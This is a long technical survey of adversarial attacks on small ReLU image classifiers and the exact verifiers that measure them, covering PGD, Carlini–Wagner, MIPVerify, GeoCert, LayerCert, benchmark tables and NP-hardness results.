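*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, divides them into fixed-budget attacks, which search for any adversarial example within a given radius, and minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest one they can find.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard fixed-budget attack. It starts from a random point within the radius, takes a step that increases the network's error, moves the point back inside the radius if it left, and repeats. To estimate distance with PGD, a researcher runs it at smaller and smaller radii, then bisects between the smallest success and the largest failure. Unlike bisection with a verifier, this gives only an upper bound on the distance.

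A minimum-norm attack builds the distance into its objective. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises

d(x, x′) + c·g(x′),

where d is the distance and g is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, or zero if the target is ahead. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the answer. If c is too small, the attack stays near x without changing the answer, and if c is too large, it finds an adversarial example but has little incentive to bring it closer. The attack therefore tries several values.

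An untargeted attack can also aim at one wrong class after another. Scionis and colleagues note that the target only guides the search, because any wrong answer found on the way counts as a success.

Both families fail on the small network if they start at the unperturbed input. Both ReLUs are off there, so the rival's score is 0 and stays 0 under any small change. The gradient is therefore zero and gives the attack no direction. The Carlini–Wagner attack also stays at its starting point, because a small move would increase d without reducing g.

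A random starting point can avoid this problem but run into another. Where both ReLUs are on, the rival's score is 2·x1, so the gradient points along x1 alone. An attack that starts there can end at (1, 0), at distance 1.5. Every point slightly closer to the input in l∞ has x1 below 1 and a rival's score below 2, so the attack has reached a local minimum. To reach (0.75, 1.25), it would have to change x2, but the gradient has no x2 component.

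### Seven attacks on 18 small networks

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, by Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi, compares attacks with exact distances on a much larger scale. They used three small architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. They trained each architecture normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added term that encourages stable ReLUs, which gave 18 networks. They removed images on which MIPVerify crashed, leaving 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR-10 test images.

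They ran seven attacks on each image, including random noise as a baseline, and kept the closest adversarial example any of them found. MIPVerify then searched for the exact l∞ distance, with a cap slightly above the attack distance. The first run was limited to 120 seconds. If it found a solution but could not prove that the solution was the nearest, a second run was allowed 7,200 seconds. The entire process, including test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours.

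The table gives the average excess over the exact distance, with each attack on its slowest and most thorough settings.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Fast Gradient | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| closest of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

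No single attack was reliable on both datasets. DeepFool was the best on CIFAR-10 but only fifth on MNIST, and Brendel–Bethge failed badly on CIFAR-10. Taking the closest adversarial example found by any attack in the pool worked much better than relying on one attack, because the attacks failed on different images.

An attack with a poor average can still improve a pool. Brendel–Bethge came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 59% of the MNIST images, more than any other attack, and its high average came from large errors on the other images. Leaving it out raised the pool's excess on MNIST from 4.1% to 6.8%. Leaving out Fast Gradient or random noise changed almost nothing.

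More computation brought little improvement. With faster settings, all the attacks together took about eight hours on a desktop computer, and the pool's excess was 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. Both the fast and thorough pools did worst on one of the adversarially trained MNIST networks, where the thorough pool's excess was 8.8% and fewer than half of its distances were within 1/255 of the exact value.

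These figures cover only the images for which MIPVerify proved it had found the nearest adversarial example. Marro and Lombardi left out the rest, on average 12% of the MNIST and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images. MIPVerify solved 56% to 100% of the images, depending on the network. If attacks do worse on the images it did not solve, the true excess is higher.

The two researchers published the adversarial examples from the attacks and MIPVerify as a dataset called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and images and compare its distances with the exact ones, without repeating the heavy computation. Researchers can also use the dataset to study where attacks fail.

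Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack can be useful without finding the nearest adversarial example, as long as its error is predictable. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, dividing by 1.1 would give the exact distance. Averaged over the networks in their data, a straight line fitted to the attack distances explained more than 99% of the variation in exact distances.

They also fitted lines meant to lie above the exact distance for only 1% of images, which would make the lines an approximate substitute for a certified radius. On held-out images, the lines were too high for at most 1.3% of images in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and for 4.1% in the remaining one. The lines are well calibrated, but they don't identify which images are the exceptions, whereas a certificate covers the particular image it was computed for.

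### The adversarial examples that PGD misses

At a fixed radius, an attack errs when it fails to find an adversarial example that exists. Tjeng and colleagues could count these failures because, for several networks, MIPVerify determined whether each test image had an adversarial example. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture, each trained to withstand l∞ perturbations of the radius shown. The last column is the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed.

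| Radius | Error without perturbation | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At radius 0.1, PGD understates the adversarial error by only 0.27 percentage points. At 0.4, it understates it by almost ten.

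Tjeng and colleagues then grouped the vulnerable images by exact distance. PGD, with one random start per image, nearly always succeeded when the exact distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the radius. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if following the gradient from its starting point leads to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is only just within the radius, there are few to find, so fewer starting points are likely to work.

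The small network shows the same effect. What happens to PGD within radius r depends on the ReLUs at its starting point:

- If both are off, the gradient is zero and PGD never moves.
- If both are on, PGD increases x1 to its limit and reaches a score of 2r − 1, which is enough only if r is at least 1.5.
- If just one is on, PGD ends in a corner with a score of 2r − 0.5, which is enough for any r from 1.25 upwards.

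At r = 2, well above the exact distance of 1.25, 62.5% of starting points lead to an adversarial example. At r = 1.3, only 46% do, but ten independent starts would still all fail only about once in 500 attempts. Restarts may help less on images, where the starting points that work could be a tiny fraction of a region with hundreds of dimensions. Carlini and colleagues tried random steps, which helped little.

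Because PGD succeeds less often when the nearest adversarial example is close to the tested radius, a network can look safer than it is. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network so that as many of its nearest adversarial examples as possible lie just inside that radius. PGD would miss many of them, and the network would appear robust.

### From small networks to large ones

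An attack's excess over the minimal distance can be measured only where that distance is known exactly, which so far means mostly small networks. Marro and Lombardi's networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters and one or two hidden layers, and none classified more than 56% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They kept the networks small because larger and deeper ones slow the solver too much, and they warn that their results may not hold for other data or defences.

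The errors may be larger elsewhere. A deeper network can divide the input space into many more linear regions, so there can be more local minima like the one at (1, 0). Some defences also make gradients uninformative without moving the adversarial examples farther away. Carlini and colleagues cite seven defences accepted at one machine-learning conference in 2018 that other researchers soon broke with better attacks. The original attacks had greatly overestimated the minimal distances for those networks.

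Attacks can miss the optimum by a wide margin even on small networks. Strong and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods with exact solvers on a related problem, maximising a network's output over a fixed region. Most of the approximate values were close to the true maximum, but some were substantially lower.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an exact test on a small network can expose a bad defence, because a defence that doesn't work on a large dataset probably doesn't work on a small one either. Passing the test gives some confidence that the defence works at larger scale, but doesn't guarantee it.

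On large networks, researchers can usually compare attacks only with each other, and even this takes care. *AttackBench* points out that the usual statistic for a minimum-norm attack is its median distance, the radius at which it succeeds on half the inputs. This can't be compared directly with a fixed-budget attack's success rate at some other radius. The median also hides large errors on individual inputs, such as those of Brendel–Bethge on MNIST.

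Scionis and colleagues plot adversarial error against radius using ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, so their curves may understate the error by an unknown amount. Adding an attack can only improve the curve. If the new attack finds no closer adversarial examples, the ensemble may have already found the exact minimal distances, or all its attacks may be stuck in the same local minima. Getting stuck together is plausible because most of the attacks follow the same gradients.

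Without an exact solver, we also can't tell how much of a wide bracket on a large network comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose proof. Marro and Lombardi's fitted lines don't help, because fitting them requires exact distances from the same network.

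## Searching outward through the linear regions

MILP solvers and GPU verifiers search over on/off patterns, regardless of where the matching regions lie in the input space. A geometric search instead starts at the input and explores the surrounding linear regions, nearest first, until it reaches a decision boundary.

Within one linear region, the nearest point on the boundary with another class can be found by solving one linear program for l1 or l∞ distance, or one quadratic program for l2. These programs are easy to solve, but the full search is difficult because there are so many regions.

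### GeoCert

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, introduced a geometric search called GeoCert. It works with faces, the flat sides of regions. Most faces separate two linear regions, but a boundary face lies on the decision boundary, where a rival's score catches up with the original class's. GeoCert keeps a queue of faces ordered by their distance from the input:

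1. Find the region that contains the input, compute the distance to each of its faces, and put them all in the queue.
2. Take the nearest face out of the queue.
3. If it is a boundary face, stop and return its distance.
4. Otherwise, cross it. If the region on the other side is new, add that region's faces to the queue with their distances.
5. Go back to step 2.

In the small network, the l2 search from (−0.5, 0) begins in the region where both ReLUs are off, which has two faces.

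| Face taken out | Distance | Region entered | Faces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 turns on, h2 off | 0.354 | only h1 on | one at 0.5, boundary at 1.77 |
| h2 turns on, h1 off | 0.354 | only h2 on | one at 0.5, boundary at 1.77 |
| h2 turns on, h1 on | 0.5 | both on | boundary at 1.5 |
| h1 turns on, h2 on | 0.5 | none, already explored | none |
| decision boundary x1 = 1 | 1.5 | stop | |

The distance to a face can be larger than the distance to the line that contains it. The face in the third row lies on the line x1 = x2, whose closest point to the input is (−0.25, −0.25), 0.354 away. But h1 is off at that point, so it isn't part of the face. The face begins at the origin, which is 0.5 from the input. GeoCert therefore has to solve a linear or quadratic program for each face instead of using the simple formula for the distance to a line.

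In l∞ the queue yields faces at 0.25 twice and at 0.5 twice, and then the slanted decision boundary at 1.25.

### Why the first boundary face gives the exact distance

A straight line from the input to any adversarial example must leave the part of the input space that GeoCert has explored, and it can only leave through a face that is still in the queue. The crossing point is no farther from the input than the adversarial example is, so the nearest face in the queue is at least as close to the input as every adversarial example. If that face is a boundary face, its nearest point is on the border, and no adversarial example can be closer.

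By the same argument, if the search runs out of time, the distance to the nearest face left in the queue is still a certified radius. The nearest boundary face already in the queue gives an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. If GeoCert stopped after the second row of the table, it would return a lower bound of 0.5 and an upper bound of 1.77.

The search relies on a proof by Jordan and colleagues that the linear regions of a ReLU network form a polyhedral complex, which means that any two regions that touch share a whole face, edge or corner. Each face therefore has at most one region on its other side, and crossing it switches exactly one ReLU, except in special cases. In contrast, the outer boundary of an arbitrary collection of overlapping polytopes can have exponentially many pieces as the dimension grows.

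### Visiting fewer regions

If GeoCert orders regions by distance alone, it has to explore every region closer than the nearest decision boundary. In the small network, that means all four regions. Some of this work is avoidable, because a region where the original class leads by a wide margin can't be close to a decision boundary.

If the lead never shrinks by more than L per unit of distance, a point where the lead is g is at least g/L from the decision boundary. GeoCert can add this amount to the distance when it orders the queue. The lead is zero on the boundary, so boundary faces keep their true distances and the answer stays exact. In the small network, L is 2 in l2 and the lead at the input is 2, so the search starts with a certified radius of 1. The queue priorities of the first two faces rise from 0.354 to 1.354. For real networks, Fast-Lip supplies a valid L, so GeoCert starts from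 Fast-Lip's certified radius and improves on it.

GeoCert can also use a known adversarial example to narrow its search. It can ignore every face farther from the input than the example, and any ReLU that is stable within that distance has no face there. Jordan and colleagues find such an example quickly by running PGD with a large radius and then doing a binary search along the line back to the input.

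On trained networks, GeoCert explored far fewer regions than the worst case. For a network with 70 ReLUs trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, it explored an average of 5.1 regions per image when it ordered faces by distance alone, and 4.2 with the extra term. For a network with 40 ReLUs trained on all ten digits, the averages were 90.3 and 27.5. Training penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero and may have kept the number of regions low.

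### Times against mixed-integer programming

Jordan and colleagues computed exact distances for 128 images of 1s and 7s on two networks, letting each method run until it finished.

| Hidden layers | Norm | Fast-Lip radius | Exact distance | GeoCert | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 10 | l∞ | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 20, 20 | l∞ | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 10, 50, 10 | l2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
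| 20, 20 | l2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The MILP was faster in every row, by up to a factor of six. The network with fewer ReLUs was harder for GeoCert because it had more linear regions around the images.

The evidence for GeoCert comes from a second experiment, on a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. Each method had five minutes per image, which was too short for either to finish. GeoCert certified a larger l2 radius than the MILP on every image. For five randomly chosen images, GeoCert's radii ranged from 1.36 to 2.50, while the MILP's were either 1 or 2.

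However, that comparison put the MILP at a disadvantage. Jordan and colleagues ran it as a series of threshold queries at 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so it could not have returned 1.9 or 2.4 even if it could certify them. They did not test a MILP that minimises the distance directly, which also produces a rising lower bound as it runs.

### LayerCert

GeoCert treats the linear regions as having no hierarchy. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) point out in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* that the network's layers divide the input space hierarchically. Each first-layer ReLU cuts the whole input space along a single hyperplane. Within each resulting piece, the inputs to the second-layer ReLUs are linear functions, so these ReLUs also make flat cuts, but the cuts run in different directions in different pieces. Each further layer subdivides the pieces again.

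LayerCert puts pieces from all levels in one queue, ordered by distance from the input. When it takes out a piece that still has layers to come, it adds the sub-piece containing the nearest point, which is at the same distance, and measures the distance to neighbouring pieces of the same level within the same parent. When it takes out a full linear region, it computes the distance to the decision boundary within that region and records it if it is the smallest yet. It stops once the next piece in the queue is no closer than the smallest distance recorded.

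This saves work in three ways. A piece from an early layer has fewer sides, so its program has fewer constraints. LayerCert doesn't measure distances between regions with different parents, since the parents' own distances already cover them. It also measures the distance to each piece only once, whereas GeoCert may measure it across several faces, as it did with the region where both ReLUs are on in the small network. Lim and colleagues prove that, when both methods order their queues by distance, each program LayerCert solves corresponds to a different program that GeoCert solves, and LayerCert's program has the same constraints or fewer.

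The levels also let LayerCert use incomplete verifiers to discard many regions at once. Before it subdivides a piece, it runs interval arithmetic with the ReLU states already fixed for that piece. If the resulting bounds guarantee that the original class scores highest throughout the piece, LayerCert can discard the piece and every region inside it.

LayerCert also starts by using CROWN's linear bound on the rival's score to rule out one side of the input space, the same idea as in *Clip-and-Verify*. In the small network, with the l2 attack distance of 1.5 as a cap, this leaves only inputs where x1 is at least about −0.005, so LayerCert begins with a certified radius of 0.495.

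Lim and colleagues tested 12 networks that tell 1s from 7s, using 100 images for each network, one processor core and a limit of 1,800 seconds per image. A search ended when it found the exact l∞ distance or proved that the distance was at least 0.3. The table shows mean times for six of the networks. Each timeout counts as 1,800 seconds in the mean, so the mean puts an upper limit on the number of timeouts, shown in the last column.

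| Hidden layers | GeoCert | GeoCert with L | LayerCert with both prunings | LayerCert finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 22.9 s | 11.1 s | 5.8 s | 100 |
| 3 × 20 | 212 s | 90 s | 22.6 s | at least 99 |
| 5 × 30 | 96 s | 70 s | 13.8 s | 100 |
| 2 × 50 | 253 s | 118 s | 24.2 s | at least 99 |
| 3 × 50 | 410 s | 317 s | 128 s | at least 93 |
| 4 × 50 | 336 s | 269 s | 53.8 s | at least 98 |

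LayerCert was faster than both versions of GeoCert on all 12 networks, in l2 and l∞, though failures of the open-source solvers inflated some of the l2 times. But for each of four slightly larger networks, with 160 to 300 ReLUs, Lim and colleagues picked ten images that no method finished within half an hour.

The LayerCert paper left a comparison with mixed-integer programming to later work. An indirect comparison is possible for the network with two layers of 20, which also appears in the GeoCert paper. On that network, LayerCert was about four times as fast as plain GeoCert and twice as fast as the version with L, while the MILP had been six times as fast as GeoCert. The solvers and computers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that LayerCert would have been faster than the MILP.

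This is probably because a geometric search has to enter regions one by one, while a single good bound in branch and bound can rule out a huge number of them at once. LayerCert's pruning can also rule out many regions at once, and it accounts for much of the speedup on several of the networks.

### Looking at only some of the regions

A program that skips regions without a proof can run on much larger networks, but its answer is only an attack distance.

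Bastani and colleagues search the input's own linear region with one linear program, which targets the class with the second-highest score. Most of the program's constraints don't affect the solution, so they start with a few, solve, add the ones that the solution violates, and repeat. This cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds on LeNet, a convolutional MNIST network. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, each image took 10 to 15 seconds.

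Even when restricted to one linear region, the linear program found adversarial examples for LeNet within an l∞ radius of 20/255 for 7.15% of the test images, compared with 1.32% for the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. When Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet on that attack's adversarial examples, the attack's success rate fell by a quarter, to 0.99%. The linear program's rate fell only from 7.15% to 6.97%, so retraining had mostly made the network more resistant to the attack it was trained on.

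Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, examine many randomly chosen linear regions. Their attack starts from an adversarial example that DeepFool found, picks random points around it and around other good candidates, and solves a quadratic program in the linear region containing each point. With their settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

Croce and Hein chose sampling over the seemingly more natural method of following the decision boundary from one region into the next. They rejected that method because the best point in a region usually lies where many faces meet, and the number of neighbouring regions grows roughly exponentially with the number of faces.

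On two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden units, the attack found the exact minimal l2 distance for all 50 test images, in two seconds or less per image. The distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack were up to 45% too high. But because the attack's search is random, only the MILP could confirm that its distances were exact. The MILP took more than 1,000 seconds per image, though the paper's own implementation of it was perhaps inefficient.

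On larger networks, the random search could only be checked against other attacks. Croce and Hein tested it on 18 networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units. On 16 of them, the Carlini–Wagner distances were on average 1.3% to 9% larger than those from the random search. But on one adversarially trained MNIST network, the random search did clearly worse than Carlini–Wagner on 79 of 1,000 images, and on one of these its distance was more than twice as large. Six further runs, each starting from the previous result, brought 24 of the 79 below the Carlini–Wagner distance. The fifth run still reduced the distance for one image by 46%, so the earlier runs had stopped well above the minimum distance for that image.

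### How far enumeration has scaled

Since LayerCert, enumeration has advanced mainly on networks with few inputs. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists every region of a network within a bounded domain, using the same levels as LayerCert. Sub-pieces of different parents never overlap, so each piece from one layer can go to a separate processor core, which subdivides it without checking the other cores' results. The paper compares Hyperlyve with two other enumeration programs, RPM and Relucent, on a 64-core processor with a one-hour limit.

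| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander game | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350 s | 1,212 s |
| Aerospace control (Rejoin) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | timeout | timeout |

Hyperlyve proves that a control system, such as a robot arm, settles into its resting state, rather than searching for adversarial examples. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease along every path the system can take. A ReLU network represents this function, and Hyperlyve checks the condition separately in each of the network's linear regions. On a robot arm with four state variables, this took 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, given the whole problem at once, both timed out after an hour. Enumerating regions can therefore be faster than branch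 and bound, but part of the speedup comes from separating the network from the arm's nonlinear equations of motion, which image classifiers don't have.

A full list of regions would also yield exact distances, but computing them would require solving a linear or quadratic program for each region and rival class. Yarbrough and colleagues don't try this, and their method is poorly suited to images. Finding a region's faces their way can take computation that grows as the number of ReLUs raised to half the number of inputs. That exponent is 4 for the largest network in the table and 392 for an MNIST image. They expect linear programs to become the better choice as the number of inputs rises. These would reduce the computation for each region, but the number of regions would remain a problem. Lim and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected number of regions that is exponential in the number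 of inputs or of ReLUs, whichever is smaller. With eight inputs the exponent stays small in any network, but with 784 it can keep growing until the network has hundreds of ReLUs.

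## Why some inputs stay unsolved

Branch and bound, bisection and geometric search can all take exponential time, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no exact method is fast on every network. But the theory concerns worst-case networks. Whether the search times out on an ordinary test image depends mostly on how the network was trained and on the perturbation radius.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

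A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, where "quick" means in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a quick method for one of them would give a quick method for all of NP. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

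(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D).

Each bracket is a clause with three literals, and every clause needs at least one true literal.

A threshold query is in NP because anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. To prove that the query is NP-complete, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* uses ReLU classifiers that compute logical formulas. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact construction of this kind. The network has one input coordinate x for each variable, running from 0 for false to 1 for true. A literal's value v is x, or 1 − x if the formula negates the variable. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

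- one for each literal, which computes ReLU(v − 1/2);
- one for the whole clause, which subtracts 1/3 from the average of the three values and applies the ReLU.

The rival class's score adds two-thirds of every literal's ReLU and subtracts every clause's ReLU.

| True literals in the clause | From the literals | From the clause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
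| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A satisfied clause adds 1/3 to the score however many of its literals are true, and an unsatisfied clause adds nothing. With m clauses, the score reaches m/3 only if some assignment satisfies all of them. Soltanalian proves that rounding every coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the score, so inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1 can't score higher than the best assignment.

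The threshold query starts from the input whose coordinates are all 1/2 and allows an l∞ radius of 1/2, which covers every input with coordinates from 0 to 1. The true class has a constant score of m/3 − 1/6. The rival class scores −m/6 at the starting input, so the network classifies that input correctly. If the formula is satisfiable, some allowed perturbation raises the rival's score to m/3 and changes the predicted class. Otherwise the rival's score never exceeds m/3 − 1/3, so the prediction stays the same. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

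A "yes" answer to a threshold query is easier to check than a "no", because a single adversarial example proves a "yes", while a "no" is a claim about every input within the radius. Marro and Lombardi point out that proving a "no" is coNP-complete. Unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect, some true "no" answers have no short proof of any kind.

They also prove that robust training is harder than verification. Finding weights that make a network robust around even one input is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. If a standard conjecture holds, this problem stays hard even for a program that can answer threshold queries instantly.

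Restricting the shape of the network doesn't remove the worst case. Soltanalian's networks have a single hidden layer, and each ReLU takes at most three inputs. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that verification is NP-complete for deep networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer.

### Approximate answers and noisy weights

Even approximating the exact distance is hard for l1 perturbations. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the exact l1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with 4,804 neurons, that factor is about 8.5. The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element and is also hard to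 approximate.

The paper's fast methods did better in practice than this limit suggests. On small trained networks, they certified l∞ radii within a factor of two or three of the exact distance. However, the methods don't guarantee this accuracy in advance, and the theorem covers only l1.

Another hope is that hard networks depend on exact coincidences between their weights, so that a little random noise would make them easy. Similarly, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is slow on some carefully built problems but fast after small random changes to their numbers.

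Soltanalian tests this idea mathematically by adding independent random noise to every weight and bias, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Even with this noise, no complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every starting network. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

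In the proof, the combined noise in up to 14m + 4 parameters could exceed the fixed difference of 1/3 between the rival's maximum score for a satisfiable formula and for one that misses by a single clause. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas in which the best assignment satisfies either all the clauses or at most 90% of them. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. The rival's maximum score is then either m/3 or at most 0.3m, and a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise moves the score by at most about 0.009m on average. Since the margin and this average both grow in proportion to m, the answer remains correct despite the noise with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8).

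The theorem shows that adding noise to the weights does not make every network easy to verify. However, it starts with a network chosen to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness suggests that exact verification takes more than polynomial time, but not that it takes exponential time. The exponential lower bound relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Because a formula can be encoded with at most four ReLUs per clause, the hypothesis implies that verification takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs in the worst case.

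In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm found by one of its models. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time for 3-SAT is 2 raised to a multiple of

n · log log n / √(log n),

which grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c > 0. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes.

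The new running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, and the threshold query is still NP-complete. The results on approximation and noise also stand, since neither depends on the refuted hypothesis. One corollary in *Towards Fast Computation* does depend on it: an explicit lower bound on the running time of any method that approximates the l1 distance to within a factor of about ln n. That bound no longer has a proof, but it could still be true because, as Fortnow notes, refuting a hypothesis doesn't refute its consequences.

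The algorithm also doesn't provide a faster verifier. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification probably has the same problem, since a formula would need many variables to represent the network's arithmetic.

The algorithm isn't useful for ordinary logic formulas either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT solvers use and from which NeuralSAT takes its conflict recording.

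### Unstable ReLUs and remaining classes

None of these theorems predicts how long a solver will take on a given trained network. Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify's running times with several properties of the networks. The table gives averages per test image for threshold queries in l∞. The training column lists the relaxation whose bound was kept tight during training, or "adversarial" for networks trained on PGD examples.

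| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | linear program | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 10 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 10 | 136 s |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | linear program | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 10 | 46 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200 | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 10 | 3.7 s |
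| MNIST, 1 layer of 500 | semidefinite program | 500 | 298 | 0 of 10 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | linear program | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 of 10 | 15 s |

The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A network's total size is a poor guide to the time needed. The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second took almost 40 times as long, and the slowest network in the table is one of the smallest, with 500 ReLUs.

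Tjeng and colleagues found that solving time rises with the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of classes left to consider. Each unstable ReLU adds a binary variable, and each remaining class is another one the prediction could change to. On the 500-unit network, MIPVerify could not prove the state of 60% of the ReLUs or rule out any class.

Both counts depend on how tight the neuron bounds are, so they may have the same underlying cause. Neither fully determines how long a query takes. The residual network has by far the most unstable ReLUs, but its queries took only 15 seconds on average. Its training kept the bounds tight enough that 95% of the images needed at most three cases. It also misclassifies 73% of the unperturbed images, which a verifier can count as failures without any search.

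The work is also spread unevenly across the images, which averages don't show. On the adversarially trained convolutional network, MIPVerify settled at least half of the images without branching, but the slowest 5% each took at least 3,529 cases and the slowest 1% at least 20,195. On the 500-unit network, 16.45% of the queries reached the limit of 1,200 seconds. These timeouts account for about 197 seconds of the 312-second average, which would be higher without the limit.

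### Why a larger radius costs more

In the small network, once the l∞ radius r exceeds 0.25, the linear program overestimates the rival's highest score by r − 0.25. The largest error that still allows a proof shrinks to zero as r approaches the exact distance of 1.25.

| Radius | Error of the relaxation | Error that a proof can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.917 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
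| 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Beyond a radius of 0.917, the verifier has to reduce the error by splitting. At 1.2 it must remove about nine-tenths of it.

When the radius is well above the exact distance, the query becomes easy again, because attacks usually find an adversarial example within the radius. If the same radius is used for a whole test set, the images most likely to stay unsolved are therefore those whose exact distance is close to it.

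Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs rose with the radius in each of three trained networks. The convolutional network trained for a radius of 0.1 was the most sensitive, with a sharp rise just beyond 0.102. Training had kept its ReLUs stable barely beyond the radius it was trained for.

Exact distances therefore take a lot of computation for images on which such a network is robust. These distances are larger than 0.1, so the search has to cover a range where many ReLUs are unstable. A threshold query at 0.1 avoids that range.

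A large radius is not necessarily slow if the network's training prepared it for that radius. Tjeng and colleagues verified four networks with the same 4,804-ReLU architecture, each at the radius it was trained for:

| Radius | Unstable ReLUs | Classes eliminated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 6.6 of 10 | 3.5 s |
| 0.2 | 116 | 5.8 of 10 | 7.3 s |
| 0.3 | 151 | 4.6 of 10 | 5.1 s |
| 0.4 | 173 | 2.7 of 10 | 5.1 s |

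Although the radius quadrupled, the number of unstable ReLUs rose by less than half. However, the error on unperturbed images rose from 1.89% to 26.13%.

This trade-off exists because a network whose ReLUs each kept one state over all valid images would compute a single linear function and could not classify images well. To be both accurate and easy to verify, a network needs ReLUs that keep one state near each image but change state between images.

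### Setting small weights to zero

The 500-unit network contained many weights close to zero, which probably had little influence on its answers. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest ones to zero, rescaled the rest to keep the total absolute size of each layer's weights the same, and ran MIPVerify again without retraining the network.

| Weights zeroed, hidden layer | Weights zeroed, output layer | Error without perturbation | Adversarial error at 0.1 | Time | Timed out |
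|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 14.36% to 30.81% | 312 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% to 25.25% | 196 s | 10.65% |
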